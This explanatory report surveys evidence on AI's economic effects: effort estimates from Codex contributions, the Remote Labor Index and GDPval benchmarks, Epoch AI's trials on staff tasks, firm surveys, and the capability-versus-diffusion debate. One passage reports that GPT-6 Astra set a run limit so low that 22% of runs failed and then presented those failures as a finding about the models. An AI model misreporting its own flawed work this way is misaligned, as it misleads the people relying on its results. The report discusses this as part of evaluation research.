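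Epoch AI tried to measure effort instead of lines of code, using the public code of OpenAI's Codex. Three AI models read each accepted change and estimated how many hours an experienced engineer would have needed to write it without AI. Epoch AI then added up the daily hours for each of 41 core contributors. In the second quarter of 2026, 8% of their working days contained more than 24 hours of estimated effort, which nobody could do by hand in a day. A year earlier the figure was 2%, but that was only about two of 101 working days.

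The estimates are rough. On a typical change, the highest of the three was 2.5 times the lowest. If the judges' estimates were 2.5 times too high, a day credited with 24 hours of work would hold less than ten. An engineer who works for three days and saves the code once would also appear to have done everything in one day. These faults make the 8% unreliable, but they don't easily explain why the share rose from about 1% at the end of 2025. The rise is decent evidence that engineers are producing more. Epoch AI says the hours are only an upper limit on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less, or built it differently.

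### Tests based on paid work

Some benchmarks take their tasks and standard of success from real commissions. The Remote Labor Index (RLI) was created by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs, the research arm of a company that sells data and testing to AI developers. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, it has 240 projects that freelancers completed through Upwork, including logos, animations, architectural plans and data analysis. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. Three trained evaluators compare the AI's work with the freelancer's, and the AI succeeds if most of them think a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good.

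When the benchmark came out in late 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8% by July 2026. In November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* listed scores of 41.3% for that model and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra. The best score thus rose from about six projects to about 99 in just over a year.

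Better harnesses account for some of the early rise. For the July tests, the Center for AI Safety raised the spending limit from $30 a project to $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and added a second agent that criticised the first one's work until it improved. But two other models tested in July with similar harnesses scored only 6.3% and 8.3%, so most of Fable 5's lead probably came from the model.

Scores depend heavily on who does the grading. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and tuned it to agree with people about older models, but it then scored the newer Claude Opus 4.8 at 18.8%, while human evaluators had given it 8.3%. One of GPT-5.5's submissions shows how this can happen. It included a malformed 3D model alongside an attractive picture of a bathroom from an image generator. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice the flaw, and AI models are still poor at using that kind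 of software. The 41.3% is Anthropic's own published figure, so it should be treated as less certain than the July scores, but the rise is too large to be ordinary noise.

The RLI also helps show when a model might be worth using for such work. If each attempt cost the full $150, Fable 5 would have cost about $950 per project that a client would accept, compared with an average of $633 when a person did the work. At a success rate of 41.3% and the same cost per attempt, the model's cost falls to about $360 per accepted project, before counting the client's time to check the work. A model can therefore improve for a long time with little effect on a market, then suddenly become worth using.

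OpenAI made the other well-known test of this kind, GDPval, which covers documents, spreadsheets and similar work from 44 occupations. Experienced professionals compare the model's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which. In December 2025 OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 had matched or beaten the experts in 70.9% of comparisons. The same model, at medium effort, succeeded on 2.5% of RLI projects. Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* attributes such differences to the content and context of the tasks. A model that writes a good report may do animation badly, so neither number measures the share of remote work that AI can do.

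More recent GDPval results are harder to find. EconoTimes noted in October 2026 that OpenAI had reported none for GPT-6 Astra. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), who have a rival benchmark to promote, object in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that GDPval chooses occupations by their share of the economy, although AI affects some fields far more than others. That weighting is reasonable for estimating AI's overall effect, but less useful for tracking the strongest models.

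Neither test measures how the systems perform in deployment, since no client was waiting for the work. In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect progress on these tests to go along with real usefulness, but they consider the tasks too self-contained to show that AI could take over a whole profession.

Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's regular work, such as planning research and designing graphics. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the requirements on average, but that a manager would have rejected or revised every piece of work. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then presented these failures as a finding about the models. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported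 that six models, including those two, still fell short of the standard for employees.

Hong and colleagues had dropped a chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it on the first try, so these results slightly understate what the models can do. Epoch AI now partly automates that job. If testers remove each task as soon as a model masters it, only tasks that the models fail will remain, however much the models improve.

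### Firms and whole economies

Good evidence about AI's effects on firms is scarce because companies rarely adopt it at random, but a gradual launch sometimes gives researchers a comparison group. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied more than 5,000 customer-support agents whose employer introduced an AI assistant to different groups at different times. Agents with the assistant resolved about 15% more problems an hour, and novices gained the most. The assistant ran on a model from the GPT-3 era, so the result is strong evidence that even weak models can help with some jobs, but it doesn't measure how much today's models help.

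Across many firms, the effects of AI had been small by early 2026. In a working paper that February, Ivan Yotzov, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues reported a survey of almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70% of firms used AI, but more than 80% reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. These are managers' opinions, and most of those three years came before AI agents were very useful. Later that year, Potts (2026) drew on research by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis to argue in *A New Report Reveals Why Robots Aren’t Taking Your Job Anytime Soon* that AI's use at work did not match the industry's claims, at least for now.

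National statistics are even less sensitive to AI's effects. Suppose people use AI for work that fills 10% of all working hours, and it cuts the time for that work by 20%. The country then needs 2% fewer hours for the same output. Spread over four years, this adds about half a percentage point a year to productivity growth, which normally varies by more than that from year to year. Unchanged national productivity growth is therefore good evidence against an economic explosion, but very weak evidence against large gains in particular jobs.

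Revenue and user numbers are available sooner. Revenue shows that customers expect a product to be worth its price, and is stronger evidence of value if they keep paying after a trial. But it can also rise because a company hired more salespeople, or fall while its models improve. For example, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced a better model at a lower price, so a customer who processed the same amount of text would have paid less. User numbers are even weaker evidence of value, because someone who asks for a recipe once a month counts the same as an engineer who works with an agent all day. Early in 2026, Claude Code wrote about 4% of the changes recorded on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, which shows that programmers used it widely but not that they got more done.

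### Capability against diffusion

Some people think only economic effects count as evidence of progress. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told Dwarkesh Patel in February 2025 that the real benchmark was the world economy growing at 10%. The argument for this view is that customers test a system on everything a job requires, including the parts no benchmark covers. The company selling the system also has no say in whether its customers' profits rise, though it can choose which benchmark scores to publish. If models keep passing harder tests while the economy hardly changes, the tests are probably missing something that matters.

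However, this standard would detect a new capability only years after it appeared. A system that could do every office job would count as no progress before its release. The robot estimates show a similar problem, since a high price can keep a working machine out of use.

Others hold that capability comes first and that *diffusion*, the spread of a technology through an economy, follows slowly. Their best example is electricity. American factories began installing electric motors in the late nineteenth century, but the economic historian Paul David found that large productivity gains came only in the 1920s, after owners had redesigned their factories around the motors. In a 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that how fast people and institutions change will limit AI's effects too. But people who hold this view can explain away any disappointing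 result as a long delay, so they should say roughly when, and in which jobs, the effects ought to appear.

Both sides can be right about different kinds of work. Epoch AI's staff had the best public models, knew how to use them and wanted to automate their tasks, so slow adoption can't explain why the models' work still needed correction. Computer programming is a better case for diffusion, because tools spread quickly there and the gains seem to be largest at firms that use them most, such as Anthropic, where METR estimated that the pace of model improvement had roughly doubled. (Some of that may have other causes.)

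Researchers could better separate the two explanations by tracking firms' results with a model that no longer changes. If firms kept getting more out of a two-year-old model as they learned to use it, adoption must have been holding them back. If their results improved only when a better model came out, capability was the more likely limit. A trial could test this by giving some firms access to a model and others the same access plus training and help with reorganising their work. A large difference between the groups would favour the diffusion account.

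Freelance markets may provide an answer sooner. A client on Upwork can hire a person for one project and use AI for the next without reorganising anything, so slow adoption would be a weak explanation if AI had little effect there. Scale Labs found that the first successes on the RLI were mostly in work such as sound effects, logos and data retrieval. If the 41.3% score reflects what clients would accept, freelancers' fees for that sort of work should fall during 2027 relative to their fees for work that models still do badly, such as transcribing music. If both sets of fees move together, the most likely explanations are that the score overstates what the models can do for a client, or that checking their work costs too much.
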